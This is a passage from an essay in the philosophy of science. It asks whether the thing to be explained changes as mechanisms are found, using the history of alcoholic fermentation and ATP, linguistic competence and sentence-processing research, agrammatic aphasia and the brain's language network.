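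A characterization also needs conditions, and Pasteur and Liebig disagreed more seriously about these. Pasteur held that fermentation never happens without living cells. Liebig thought it was a chemical process like any other. If Liebig was right, it should be possible to get fermentation from the contents of dead yeast, but nobody could. In 1846 a chemist named Lüdersdorff ground one gram of yeast for an hour, added sugar, and did not get a single bubble of gas. A chemist in Liebig's laboratory ground his for six hours with a similar result. The chemists blamed the method, arguing that the yeast had changed during the long exposure to air. Pasteur also tried grinding and freezing yeast, and failed. Harden suspected Pasteur had simply used an unsuitable yeast, since some strains yield no active extract by any method.

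### One enzyme for the whole conversion

The German chemist Eduard Buchner produced fermentation without cells in 1897. His paper *Alcoholic fermentation without yeast cells* describes grinding a kilogram of brewer's yeast with a kilogram of quartz sand and 250 grams of kieselguhr, a powdery rock, then squeezing the paste in a hydraulic press to get half a liter of clear yellow juice. He and his brother Hans had wanted the juice for medical experiments and added sugar only to preserve it, but the sugar began to ferment.

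Like live yeast, the juice fermented cane sugar, glucose, fructose and maltose but not lactose. It still fermented sugar after Buchner saturated it with chloroform and after he passed it through a filter that holds back all yeast cells. He concluded that a dissolved substance, "doubtless a protein", caused the fermentation, and named it zymase.

Some critics tried to defend Pasteur's condition by suggesting that the juice contained fragments of living matter. Any such fragments would have had to survive being precipitated with alcohol and ether, dried to a powder and redissolved, because the juice still caused fermentation after this treatment. Harden remarked that calling such material living would require a new conception of life.

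Buchner's experiment therefore changed both the mechanism, by giving researchers a part to study, and the description, by removing living cells from the conditions that fermentation requires. The features of fermentation stayed the same. In his Nobel lecture, *Cell-free fermentation*, Buchner (1907) reported alcohol and carbon dioxide in the same proportions as with live yeast.

Buchner's proposal of zymase directly localized the entire conversion of sugar to alcohol in a single enzyme. He had some doubts from the start, writing that he had done too few experiments to identify the active substance and that the known enzymes did something much simpler. They split molecules by adding water, whereas turning sugar into alcohol requires breaking bonds between carbon atoms. Others already believed that several enzymes were involved. *Building Interlevel Theories* (Bechtel 1986) recounts that they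 also believed these enzymes were part of a complex living structure, and that Buchner and his allies rejected both ideas together.

Experiments soon cast doubt on the proposal. The English biochemists Arthur Harden and William Young boiled some juice, which destroyed its power to ferment sugar, and added it to fresh juice. The fresh juice then fermented far more sugar than it did alone. They also forced juice through a gelatin filter that separated it into two fractions. Neither fraction fermented sugar by itself, but the two together did. Harden and Young (1906) concluded in *The alcoholic ferment of yeast-juice. Part II* that zymase depends on a small substance that survives heating. Biochemists call such a substance a coenzyme.

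By 1907 Buchner expected to need two enzymes as well as the coenzyme. He thought that one enzyme turned sugar into lactic acid and that another turned lactic acid into alcohol and carbon dioxide:

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₃H₆O₃ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

This was wrong, since yeast does not make alcohol by way of lactic acid. Dividing the activity into finer operations was the ordinary response to failure. It changed the proposed mechanism but not the phenomenon to be explained, because the chain still began with sugar and ended with the same two products.

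### Elements, ferments and molecular groups

Chemists who accepted that fermentation had several steps still needed a way to define a step. Bechtel (2005), in *Mental Mechanisms*, argues that they had looked for the component operations at two levels, one too low and the other too high.

The low level was the chemical elements. Lavoisier had described fermentation as an exchange in which part of the sugar gains oxygen and becomes carbon dioxide, while the rest loses oxygen and becomes alcohol. This description accounts for the elements correctly, but it gives little help in finding the steps. Glucose, lactic acid and acetic acid all contain carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, so a chemist who tracks only the elements can't tell a solution in which glucose has turned into lactic acid from one in which nothing has happened.

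At the high level, chemists described the steps in the same terms as the whole process. They broke glucose down with alkalis into several three-carbon compounds, such as methylglyoxal, and then tested whether yeast could ferment these compounds as fast as it ferments sugar. According to Bechtel, it was a standard maxim that nothing could be an intermediate unless it passed this test. If A turns into B, B into C and C into D, a supply of B should reach D at least as fast as a supply of A, but only if the steps form a simple line and the extract contains everything that B needs.

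Harden and Young found that a sugar carrying two phosphate groups, hexosediphosphate, formed in their juice. It fermented very slowly, so they applied the maxim and concluded that it was a by-product. It is actually an intermediate, and it fermented slowly because preparing the juice had destroyed some of the enzymes needed. In 1914, Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb proposed a pathway that ran through methylglyoxal, which living yeast cannot ferment at all. Chemists waived the maxim in this case, reasoning that methylglyoxal added from outside might behave differently from methylglyoxal made in the cell. The pathway was incorrect, but it was the leading account for about twenty years.

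Bechtel's objection goes beyond the maxim's unreliability. "Fermentation" names what the whole system does, so reporting that methylglyoxal ferments, or fails to, doesn't describe what happens to it. The objection is fair, but the test had some value, because pyruvic acid passed it and is on the pathway.

Organic chemists supplied better terms. They had found that organic molecules consist of groups of atoms attached to a carbon skeleton, and that a typical reaction adds, removes or moves one group. Phosphorylation adds a phosphate group. Decarboxylation removes carbon dioxide. Oxidation, in pathways like this one, usually removes a pair of hydrogen atoms. With these operations one can write the last two steps in yeast as:

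pyruvic acid → acetaldehyde + CO₂

acetaldehyde + 2 H → alcohol

Each of the two steps is a familiar type of reaction rather than a small fermentation, and chemists could look for each one, and for an enzyme that carries it out, separately. *Mechanism of enzyme action* (1929) explains that a chain of such steps was necessary because the sugar molecule contains none of the groups found in the products, so they must arise along the way. Bechtel thinks that psychology still lacks an equivalent vocabulary for the mind's operations.

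The new vocabulary changed the functional decomposition but not yet the phenomenon to be explained, since the steps together still had to convert sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide.

### Phosphate, first without energy

Harden and Young had meanwhile discovered that fermentation needs phosphate. When they added phosphate to fermenting juice, the output of carbon dioxide rose sharply for a while and then fell back to its former rate. The extra gas matched the added phosphate almost molecule for molecule. In one experiment they calculated that the dose should yield 38.9 cubic centimeters of extra gas and got 38. A second dose of the same size gave 39.

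Harden explained these results with two reactions. In the equations, R stands for a unit of a metal such as sodium:

2 C₆H₁₂O₆ + 2 R₂HPO₄ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂ + 2 H₂O + C₆H₁₀O₄(PO₄R₂)₂

C₆H₁₀O₄(PO₄R₂)₂ + 2 H₂O → C₆H₁₂O₆ + 2 R₂HPO₄

In the upper reaction, one sugar molecule becomes alcohol and carbon dioxide while another takes up two phosphates. In the lower one, an enzyme slowly frees these phosphates for reuse. Harden thought that this slow release held fermentation to its normal rate. As evidence, he and Young added phosphate to one sample of juice whenever the phosphate ran low. The sample gave off an average of 15 cubic centimeters of gas every five minutes for an hour and a quarter, compared with 3 without added phosphate.

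If one adds the two equations, the phosphate, the sugar phosphate, the water and one of the sugar molecules all cancel. What remains is

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

which is Gay-Lussac's equation. Harden had made the mechanism much more complicated, with a second enzyme and a cycle, and it was still a mechanism for exactly the same phenomenon.

Chemists also did not yet connect phosphate with energy. In the *Award ceremony speech* of December 1929, when Harden shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hans von Euler-Chelpin, the speaker still said that the primary function of phosphate was to form a sugar phosphate. Harden and Young had shown more than twenty years earlier that phosphate mattered.

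### Muscle and the role of ATP

The connection came from muscle research, where scientists had always wanted to know what supplies the energy for contraction. Working muscle makes lactic acid from stored carbohydrate. Before 1920, researchers generally treated this process as a separate subject from alcoholic fermentation, but they gradually found that the two share nearly all their reactions.

Most of them assumed that producing lactic acid powered the muscle directly. Einar Lundsgaard, who was studying something else, noticed that frog muscles poisoned with iodoacetate went on contracting for a time but produced no lactic acid. Instead they used up phosphocreatine, a compound that gives off a lot of heat when it loses its phosphate. Chemists had recently isolated another such compound, adenosine triphosphate (ATP), which carries three phosphates in a row. In 1932 Otto Meyerhof and Karl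 Lohmann combined these findings and proposed that the breakdown of ATP supplies the energy to rebuild phosphocreatine, and that the breakdown of sugar supplies the energy to rebuild ATP.

The following year Gustav Embden proposed a pathway in which most of the intermediates carry phosphate groups. According to Bechtel, the chemical data for this were already available. One chemist had isolated a key intermediate, 3-phosphoglyceric acid, but had taken it for a side product. Unlike others, Embden started from the fact that working muscle releases phosphate and looked for a pathway to match. He was partly lucky, because most of that phosphate comes from phosphocreatine and ATP, not the source he had in mind.

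By the end of the 1930s biochemists had worked out the main steps of fermentation and could count the ATP used and made for each molecule of glucose. The cell uses two ATP to attach phosphates to the sugar, which then splits into two three-carbon fragments. Each fragment later yields two ATP, so the cell makes four in total, a net gain of two.

The cell also has to recycle a coenzyme called NAD⁺, which takes a pair of hydrogen atoms from each fragment and becomes NADH. The cell has only a small stock of NAD⁺, so the pathway would soon stop if nothing turned NADH back into NAD⁺. Yeast does this by passing the hydrogen to acetaldehyde, which becomes alcohol. Muscle passes it to pyruvic acid, which becomes lactic acid.

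### The two equations compared

If we leave out electric charges and write Pᵢ for free phosphate and ADP for ATP that has lost one phosphate, the net equation for yeast is now:

C₆H₁₂O₆ + 2 ADP + 2 Pᵢ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂ + 2 ATP + 2 H₂O

| Term | Gay-Lussac's equation | ATP equation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 1 used | 1 used | No change |
| Alcohol | 2 made | 2 made | No change |
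| Carbon dioxide | 2 made | 2 made | No change |
| ADP | Absent | 2 used | It receives the phosphate |
| Phosphate | Absent | 2 used | In Harden's scheme it became free again and canceled, but here it ends up in ATP |
| ATP | Absent | 2 made | The cell makes four and spends two |
| Water | Absent | 2 made | Joining a phosphate to ADP releases one molecule of water |
| NAD⁺ | Absent | Absent | The cell restores as much as it uses |

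Subtracting Gay-Lussac's equation from the ATP equation leaves the part that is new:

2 ADP + 2 Pᵢ → 2 ATP + 2 H₂O

This reaction needs energy, which the breakdown of the sugar provides. The yeast later uses the ATP for growth and other work, which turns it back into ADP and phosphate. If we include this use, the new terms cancel, leaving Gay-Lussac's equation. Both equations are therefore true of the same yeast. Gay-Lussac's describes what enters and leaves the vat, while the ATP equation describes what the pathway contributes to the cell before the cell uses it up.

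### Did the explanandum change?

A skeptic could say that what was to be explained never changed. Chemists kept asking how yeast turns sugar into alcohol, and the answer got longer. Much of the record fits this reading. Every scheme from Lavoisier's to Embden's had to account for the known end products. Bechtel and Richardson do not use fermentation as their main example of a reconstituted phenomenon. In *Discovering Complexity* they discuss it in the chapter before that example, "Integrated Mechanisms", whose section titles, as the bookseller AbeBooks lists them, run from a direct localization in zymase to a linear model and then to an integrated system.

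The skeptic can also point out that ATP is part of the mechanism even if one only wants to explain how yeast makes alcohol. Yeast needs ATP to begin breaking down glucose and ADP to finish. A chemist with no interest in how cells live would eventually have had to discover both to explain why fermentation slows or stops.

The idea that fermentation provides energy is more than fifty years older than the mechanism that explains how, which is a further difficulty for the view that the discovery of ATP produced the new description. Pasteur had concluded by 1875 that fermentation is what life does without oxygen, and that cells cut off from air use the energy released by breaking down substances such as sugar. He applied this idea well beyond yeast. In *Scientific Papers*, he recalls offering a bet that grapes placed in carbonic acid gas (carbon dioxide) would start to make alcohol, because their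 cells would take on the role of yeast cells.

However, Bechtel does use a closely related case in *Biological Mechanisms* as an example of reconstituting a phenomenon. Researchers first regarded metabolism as the way organisms generate heat. After the discovery of ATP, they saw it as the way organisms convert the energy in food into a substance that can power other processes. But this example concerns metabolism in general. It doesn't settle the question for yeast, because nobody had thought that the point of studying fermentation was to explain heat.

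How biologists now use the word is better evidence. LibreTexts' *Fermentation* describes it as returning electrons to a derivative of the molecule they came from, usually to restore an oxidizing agent such as NAD⁺. This description leaves out alcohol and fits a muscle that makes lactic acid as well as yeast that makes alcohol. Making alcohol, once the thing to be explained, is now one of several ways to restore NAD⁺.

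Yeast juice treated with arsenate can fit one description of fermentation but not the other. Arsenate is chemically similar to phosphate and can take its place at one step of the pathway. Sugar then still becomes alcohol and carbon dioxide, but the pathway makes no more ATP than it uses. This counts as normal fermentation by Gay-Lussac's equation but fails as a way of capturing energy, which would be impossible if the explanandum had stayed the same throughout.

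The skeptic therefore seems right about the years up to about 1930. Apart from Buchner's correction to the conditions for fermentation, only the mechanism changed. The description also changed in the 1930s, when biochemists made Pasteur's idea precise and put the capture of energy at the center of the subject. This change was milder than the one in genetics because they added to a description that remained true.

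The new description also owed less to the failure of zymase than to people who studied muscle and had a different question. The failure led chemists to look for more enzymes and smaller steps, and eventually to a mechanism with cycles in it. The muscle researchers' question seems to have helped with the mechanism too, if Bechtel is right that Embden found the phosphorylated intermediates because he was thinking about working muscle while others were looking only for a chemical route.

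The brewer's question remains, and Gay-Lussac's equation still answers part of it by setting the maximum yield at about 51 grams of alcohol from 100 grams of glucose. Later biochemistry adds the steps in between and a reason why yeast makes alcohol at all, which is that the hydrogen taken from the sugar has to be passed to another molecule.

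## Linguistic competence and the search for its parts

Broca was trying to find the source of a behavior when he assigned articulate speech to an area of the brain in 1861. A century later, the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that a theory of language should describe what people know. Psychologists soon looked for the parts of this knowledge by measuring how long people took to understand sentences, and neurologists looked for them by studying the effects of strokes.

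### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of that knowledge in actual situations. Performance also depends on memory, attention and other factors. English lets a speaker put one clause inside another, as in "The mouse the cat chased escaped." Doing so twice gives "The mouse the cat the dog bit chased escaped." Most people can't follow this, although it only says that a dog bit a cat that chased a mouse, and the mouse escaped. Chomsky held that competence includes the rule, with no limit on how often it applies, and that listeners can't follow the sentence because they run out of memory. Similarly, someone who knows how to multiply may be unable to multiply two six-digit numbers without paper.

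Linguists now had to explain which sentences a speaker's knowledge allows, and they treated limits of memory as inhibiting conditions under which that knowledge fails to show. Their main evidence was speakers' judgments of which sentences sound acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* describes this approach as valuing highly abstract, covering-law explanations. These derive facts about a language from general principles and do not require finding the parts of linguistic competence.

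Chomsky also treated language as something biological, which encouraged people to look for parts anyway. Müller (2013) contrasts this view with that of the earlier linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who saw language mainly as a social system. Müller thinks the phrase "language in the brain" is misleading because it suggests one object inside another, though he grants that research guided by this picture has produced important insights.

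Language is a minor example in the chapters where Bechtel and Richardson set out their method. *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery* mentions Chomsky only for his argument that too many possible languages fit what a child hears, so a child learning to speak must begin with assumptions that rule most of them out. Bechtel and Richardson also call their own model part of a theory of scientific "competence", because it ignores scientists' quirks and social circumstances. They built their account of reconstituted phenomena on genetics, so linguistic competence is better treated as a further test of that account than as part of the original case for it.

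It also differs from the genetic case in its timing. Chomsky introduced competence before the failed searches for a part, not in response to them.

### Timing the transformations

Chomsky's first grammar, in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), uses transformations to derive complicated sentences from the structures behind simple ones. For "The nurse called the driver," one transformation gives the passive, "The driver was called by the nurse," and another gives the negative, "The nurse did not call the driver." Together they give "The driver was not called by the nurse."

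Chomsky had wanted a compact account of the structure of a language, as Bechtel points out. The psychologist George Miller and others asked whether people also carry out the transformations in their heads. If they do, each one should take time. *Syntacticians have effectively used just one kind of probe* (2014), an essay on a linguistics blog, calls the idea "simple and appealing", and psychologists gave it a grand name, the derivational theory of complexity. In its plainest form it says that the time needed to process a sentence is

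*T* = *T*₀ + *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ

where *T*₀ is the time for the simple sentence and each *t* is the time for one transformation. Fortis recounts that a large part of the research on how people process syntax came to consist of comparing their performance with the complexity that the grammar assigned.

Early results were encouraging. In *A Chronometric Study of Some Relations Between Sentences* (1964), Miller and Kathryn McKean showed people a sentence, asked them to transform it mentally, and had them press a button when they were ready to look for the result in a list. Making a sentence both passive and negative took about as long as the times for the two separate changes added together. But because people were told to perform the transformations, the experiment could not show that they do so when they simply listen.

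Harris Savin and Ellen Perchonock avoided that problem in *Grammatical Structure and the Immediate Recall of English Sentences* (1965). They read people a sentence followed by eight unrelated words and asked them to repeat the sentence and then as many of the words as they could. If transformations take up room in memory, a more transformed sentence should leave less room for the words.

| Sentence | Words recalled, on average | Loss compared with the simple active |
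|---|---|---|
| Simple active | 5.27 | None |
| Passive | 4.55 | 0.72 |
| Negative | 4.44 | 0.83 |
| Negative and passive | 3.48 | 1.79 |

The separate losses for negative and passive sentences add up to 1.55 words, close to the 1.79 that people lost when a sentence was both. This looks like good evidence for separate operations, but the passive might take up more memory just because it is longer. "The nurse called the driver" has five words, and its passive has seven.

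The pattern did not hold when psychologists tried other sentences. Dan Slobin (1966), in *Grammatical Transformations and Sentence Comprehension in Childhood and Adulthood*, asked people whether sentences matched pictures. Passives were harder than actives when either party could have performed the action, as when one child chases another. The difference largely disappeared when only one could, as when a girl waters flowers. But a transformation should take the same time in both cases.

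Jerry Fodor, Thomas Bever and Merrill Garrett collected more failures in *The Psychology of Language* (1974). The grammar of the time derived "the red house" from "the house that is red", but people do not find the shorter phrase harder. It also derived "The driver was called" by deleting the end of a longer passive, so the short sentence should have been harder than the long one, but it isn't. The grammar had also changed by then. In the 1965 version, the structure underlying a negative sentence already contained a negation marker, so some earlier counts of transformations no longer applied.

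Fodor, Bever and Garrett kept part of the original idea. They concluded that listeners work out the structures the grammar assigns to a sentence, but without using transformations. Bever had suggested some of the methods listeners use instead. For example, a listener who hears a noun, a verb and another noun may assume that the first noun names the one acting. This shortcut usually works in English, but it fails for sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", where someone raced the horse.

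So the psychologists kept their description of sentences but changed their account of how grammar relates to processing. They had treated the grammar as a list of operations, and now they treated it as a description of the result that the operations must reach.

### Rules without matching operations

Others thought that this gave up too much. In *The role of grammars in models of language use*, Berwick and Weinberg (1982) pointed out that the timing test depends on two assumptions besides the grammar. One is that the mind performs its operations one after another. The other is that the system that analyzes sentences uses rules in more or less the same format as the grammar. If operations can run at the same time, more computation need not take longer. In the extreme case where all of them start together, the sum gives way to the slowest:

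*T* = *T*₀ + max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

Suppose the passive adds 0.9 seconds and the negative adds 0.4 (both figures are invented). A sentence with both takes 1.3 extra seconds if the operations run in sequence, but only 0.9 if they run in parallel.

The reverse problem also arises, because a steady increase in time doesn't prove that operations run in sequence. Abrahamsen and Bechtel, in *Phenomena and Mechanisms*, illustrate this with an experiment on memory by Saul Sternberg. People memorized a short list of digits and then said whether another digit was on it. For a list of *s* digits, their average time in milliseconds was

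392.7 + 37.9*s*

That comes to about 469 milliseconds for two digits and 620 for six. Sternberg inferred that people check the digits one at a time, at 37.9 milliseconds each. Other psychologists have since explained the same data with mechanisms that check all the digits at once.

Berwick and Weinberg therefore had a fair objection to the way psychologists had used the evidence. But their reply also made the grammar harder to test, because someone who can choose after the experiment which operations run in parallel can fit almost any set of times. To make a prediction, they would have to specify the analyzer in advance. The linguist Joan Bresnan instead reduced the amount of computation by removing transformations from the grammar. Hunter (2019), in *What sort of cognitive hypothesis is a derivational theory of grammar?*, argues that derivations can still contribute testable claims about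 the mind beyond those contributed by the structures they produce.

Abrahamsen and Bechtel entirely separate the rule for forming the past tense from the mechanism that produces it. English forms the past tense of regular verbs by adding "-ed" and has irregular forms such as "gave" and "flew". One theory proposes a mental operation for each part of this description, one that applies the rule and another that looks up the exceptions. The rival theory uses a single artificial neural network for both. In a model by Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman, 18 input units encode the sounds of an invented verb, 20 hidden units transform the pattern, and the output units give the past tense, but no unit stands for a verb or for the rule.

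The network also had to reproduce a pattern in how children learn verbs. A two-year-old may say "went", switch to "goed" at three, and return to "went" by four or five. Defenders of the rule say the child has discovered "-ed" and applies it too widely. Networks can show a similar decline and recovery in accuracy as regular and irregular patterns compete for the same connections. However, critics found serious faults in the first such model, including abrupt changes in its training data.

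Abrahamsen and Bechtel suggest that both sides may be partly right, because the rule might describe the phenomenon while a network produces it. They mention reconstituting the phenomenon, but say that this case instead involves a change in how the two explanations relate. Their proposal fits Bechtel's complaint that psychologists had described the mind's inner operations in the vocabulary of whole behaviors, much as early chemists had described the steps of fermentation in terms of the whole process. The proposal would disappoint anyone who wanted the grammar to explain speech, because the rule would only describe the past tense and the network would explain it.

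### Agrammatism

Neurologists had their own division of language, between producing speech and understanding it. Patients with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and with effort, and often leave out small words and endings, as in "boy… kick… ball", but they seem to understand much of what others say. Patients with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense and understand poorly. The traditional account therefore treated Broca's aphasia mainly as a disorder of production and Wernicke's as one of comprehension.

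Alfonso Caramazza and Edgar Zurif (1976) cast doubt on this division in *Dissociation of Algorithmic and Heuristic Processes in Language Comprehension*. They tested five patients with Broca's aphasia, five with Wernicke's, and five with conduction aphasia, whose main difficulty is repeating what they hear. Each patient heard a sentence and chose the matching picture. Some sentences, such as "The apple that the boy is eating is red", could be understood from the meanings of their words alone, because apples don't eat. Others, such as "The girl that the boy is chasing is tall", required syntax to work out who was chasing whom.

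The patients with Broca's aphasia chose the correct picture about 90 percent of the time when the meanings of the words were enough to identify it. When they needed syntax to tell the correct picture from one with the roles reversed, they did about as well as guessing. Their apparently good understanding had come from knowing what usually happens.

This led many researchers to redescribe the disorder. If the same patients lose grammar in speaking and in listening, a single loss of syntax might explain both. Researchers now divided language into components (syntax and meaning) rather than activities (speaking and understanding). The new description also suggested a new direct localization, with syntax in Broca's area. But the experiment gave a reason for caution about this localization, because patients with conduction aphasia showed the same pattern, and their damage is typically further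 back in the brain.

The description soon ran into a more direct problem. In *Sensitivity to Grammatical Structure in So-called Agrammatic Aphasics*, Marcia Linebarger, Myrna Schwartz and Eleanor Saffran (1983) studied four patients who spoke without much grammar and failed to understand sentences whose meaning depended on it. The researchers read the patients sentences of ten types and asked only whether each was good English. One of the ungrammatical sentences was "How many did you see birds in the park?"

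A simple percentage can mislead in such a test, because a patient may tend to accept everything. The researchers therefore used a measure called *A*′. If *H* is the proportion of good sentences that the patient accepts and *F* the proportion of bad ones, and *H* is at least as large as *F*, then

*A*′ = ½ + (*H* − *F*)(1 + *H* − *F*) / 4*H*(1 − *F*)

A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A patient who accepts 90 percent of the good sentences scores about 0.91 if they also accept 20 percent of the bad ones, but only 0.5 if they accept 90 percent of the bad ones. The four patients scored well above chance on most of the ten types. They had more trouble with sentences where one word must agree with another some distance away, as in "The little girl fell down, didn't it?"

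People who have lost syntax should not be able to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Linebarger, Schwartz and Saffran considered that the patients might analyze a sentence correctly but fail to use the analysis to work out who did what to whom, or that they might have too little processing capacity to do everything at once. Either way, the patients would have trouble using syntax, though a defender of the earlier description, that they had lost it, could reply that judging a sentence requires less syntax than understanding it.

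Yosef Grodzinsky narrowed the description instead. In Chomsky's later theories, the subject of a passive sentence has moved from the object's position and left an unpronounced trace there. The trace marks the subject as whoever underwent the action. Grodzinsky proposed that patients with agrammatism lose only the traces. A patient who hears "The boy was pushed by the girl" assumes that the boy acts, because the first noun usually names the one who acts. But "by" marks the girl as the one who acts too, so the patient has to guess between them. On this account, patients should understand active sentences and score 50 percent on passive ones.

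Many patients do not fit the predicted pattern. *Comprehension of Reversible Sentences in "Agrammatism"* (Rita Berndt, Charlotte Mitchum and Anne Haendiges, 1996) reviewed 64 sets of published results. Roughly a third showed the pattern, another third were above chance on both kinds of sentence, and the rest were at chance on both. Grodzinsky and his colleagues replied that patients who guess will vary by luck, so researchers should look at the group. Luck does explain some of the spread, since someone guessing on ten sentences gets at least eight right about 5 percent of the time, but it seems unlikely to explain exceptions this common.

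Healthy people can also resemble the patients. In *Language Deficits, Localization, and Grammar* (2001), Frederic Dick, Elizabeth Bates and colleagues gave students degraded or speeded-up speech and found that the students had particular trouble with the same kinds of sentence as the patients, including passives. Nobody would attribute the students' trouble to a loss of traces, so the result favors describing the patients' problem as a difficulty in processing, at least for comprehension.

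The 1976 redescription had therefore corrected one mistake by recognizing that patients with Broca's aphasia have trouble understanding as well as speaking, but it introduced another by attributing both problems to the loss of a single component. That is the simplest explanation of both, and a search for a syntax area depends on it.

### The language network

Recent brain research has moved from Broca's area to a set of regions, partly because the old name is ambiguous. *Cognitive neuroscience of language* reports a survey in which researchers disagreed about what "Broca's area" and "Wernicke's area" refer to, and recommends specific anatomical labels instead. Another reason is that the position of language regions varies from person to person, so averaging many brains can blur neighboring regions together.

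The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues locate the brain's language regions separately in each person. They scan people reading sentences and strings of made-up words, and pick out the places that respond more to the sentences. These lie mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. In *The Language Network as a Natural Kind Within the Broader Landscape of the Human Brain* (2024), Fedorenko, Anna Ivanova and Tamar Regev argue that the regions work as one system, which responds to spoken and written language but hardly at all to arithmetic, music or computer code. So localization has had some success for language as a whole.

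Localization has been less successful within the language network. In *Lack of Selectivity for Syntax Relative to Word Meanings Throughout the Language Network*, Fedorenko, Idan Blank and colleagues (2020) used three tests whose results others had taken as evidence of a region for syntax. One compared the response to a grammatical error with the response to a word whose meaning did not fit. No region responded more strongly to syntax than to word meaning in any of the three tests, and some responded more strongly to word meaning.

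Christophe Pallier and colleagues had found signs of a separation in 2011. They showed people sequences of twelve words made up of phrases of different lengths, from single unconnected words to a whole sentence. Activity rose with phrase length. When they replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with made-up words, which keeps the structure but removes most of the meaning, activity still rose in some frontal and temporal regions but not in others. In *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics Throughout the Language Network*, Cory Shain and colleagues (2024) reexamined the question by locating the regions in each person individually. They found sensitivity to both structure and meaning across the network, though to differing degrees.

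The language network may still divide its labor in some way other than between syntax and meaning. Regev and colleagues (2024) recorded from electrodes in the brains of patients awaiting surgery for epilepsy. They found groups of neurons that seem to combine information over about one, four or six words. The groups lay close together, so a scanner that averages over many thousands of neurons would tend to mix them. The network could therefore have separate parts even if scans don't show them. The findings also suggest a different functional decomposition, based on how long a stretch of language each group of neurons handles.

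In *The Extended Language Network* (2025), Agata Wolna and colleagues scanned 772 people and found more regions that respond selectively to language, including some in the cerebellum and the hippocampus. The network still takes up only about 1.2 percent of the brain's volume with these regions included, and their contribution is unknown. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, also from 2025, Colton Casto and colleagues propose that the language network extracts only a fairly shallow meaning, and that to understand a story fully, the brain has to send information on to regions that handle memories, places and other people's thoughts, among other things. If they are right, "understanding a sentence" covers at least two activities, and a search for both inside the language network would fail for reasons unrelated to syntax.

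Defenders of a distinct syntactic region have several replies. Angela Friederici and her colleagues locate the basic operation of combining two words into a phrase in the rear part of Broca's area, partly based on scans of people reading very short phrases. In *The Cortical Organization of Syntax*, William Matchin and Gregory Hickok (2020) instead locate the building of sentence structure mainly in the posterior temporal lobe. They assign part of Broca's area the narrower role of ordering words and endings for speech.

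Matchin also objects to how Fedorenko's group draws the comparison. Knowing a word includes knowing its syntax. For example, "devour" and "dine" are both about eating, but "devour" needs an object and "dine" can't take one. An experiment that changes the words will also change syntactic information, so a region that handles syntax should respond to changes in words as well as changes in syntax. This seems a good objection to inferring that syntax and word knowledge are the same thing, but it gives no positive evidence that they are separate.

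Stroke patients provide more positive evidence. *Agrammatism and Paragrammatism* (Matchin et al., 2020) compared people who leave out grammatical words and endings with people who use plenty of grammar but get it wrong. Omission was associated with damage to the frontal lobe, and misuse with damage further back, in the temporal lobe. Studying damage can show that a region is necessary, which scanning a healthy brain cannot. But this evidence concerns speaking, while most of Fedorenko's concerns understanding, so both research groups could be right about what they measured.

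Matchin and Hickok, two of the most prominent defenders of a syntactic brain region, do not think that understanding a sentence's structure generally depends on Broca's area. They have therefore given up the localization that made the 1976 redescription attractive.

### Redescription or shield

Critics of Chomsky complain that the distinction between competence and performance protects his theories from evidence. When people's reaction times did not match the grammar, linguists could blame the system that analyzes sentences. When a patient fails to understand a passive sentence, they can say that the knowledge is intact and only its use is impaired. Linguists can also discount acceptability judgments, the main evidence for competence. Many people accept "More people have been to Russia than I have" until they try to say what it means. Linguists say that it is ungrammatical but sounds fine,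 and that the sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog is grammatical but sounds terrible. If they can overrule judgments in both directions, it may be unclear what would count against a proposed rule.

Defenders can reply that other sciences idealize too. A physicist who ignores friction is not hiding from evidence, because friction is real and measurable. The same holds for the memory limits that are said to make nested clauses hard. This appeal to performance correctly predicts that people can work out the hard sentence with a pencil and enough time, and limits on memory are well known from tasks that don't involve language.

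The distinction between knowledge of language and its use also made a claim about competence testable in the study of aphasia. If patients with Broca's aphasia had lost their knowledge of syntax, as some said, they should fail at judging whether sentences are grammatical, and Linebarger, Schwartz and Saffran tested this. Their result would be hard to state without some such distinction. The distinction's weakness is that "impaired use" is a very broad description, which is informative only if it specifies which use is impaired and what would make it easier.

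The reply is weakest for reaction times. Psychologists had drawn a clear prediction from the grammar and two further assumptions, and the prediction failed. Dropping an assumption was reasonable, but for some time there was no agreed theory of the analyzer to replace it. If a theory of competence is compatible with any pattern of reaction times, then the times that happen to fit it are not evidence for it.

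Some philosophers deny that linguistics is part of psychology. Michael Devitt argues that a grammar describes a language, meaning the sentences people produce, and that whether the rules are in anyone's head is a separate question. On his view, the timing experiments could never have refuted a grammar. *Psychosyntax* argues instead that people's minds do contain syntactic rules and principles. It draws on behavioral and brain studies and does not assume that any of these rules or principles are innate. Anyone who uses such studies to support mental rules has to accept that other studies might count against them.

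The failure to find separate regions for syntax and word meaning in the language network counts against the claim, which many linguists found natural, that each component in their description has its own place in the brain. It doesn't show that they were wrong to describe syntax and word meaning separately, because two kinds of knowledge can share the same neurons.

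## Whether two mechanisms mean two phenomena

Linguists can keep describing syntax and word meaning separately even if the same neurons handle both. But when neuroscientists find two mechanisms behind a single description, they often conclude that they had mistaken two phenomena for one. The standard example is memory.

### Patient H.M. and the argument for splitting

In the 1950s a surgeon removed the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, from both sides of a man's brain to stop life-threatening epileptic seizures. The man, whom researchers called H.M., could still read and write, and he remembered much of his childhood. But he could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. He could learn new skills, though he did not remember learning them. In psychologists' terms, he lost declarative memory (memory for facts and events) but kept procedural memory (memory for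 how to do things).

Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, sets out the argument that researchers built on such cases. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. Damage can disrupt declarative and procedural memory independently of each other.
2. If damage can disrupt two abilities independently, they have different mechanisms.
3. So declarative and procedural memory have different mechanisms.
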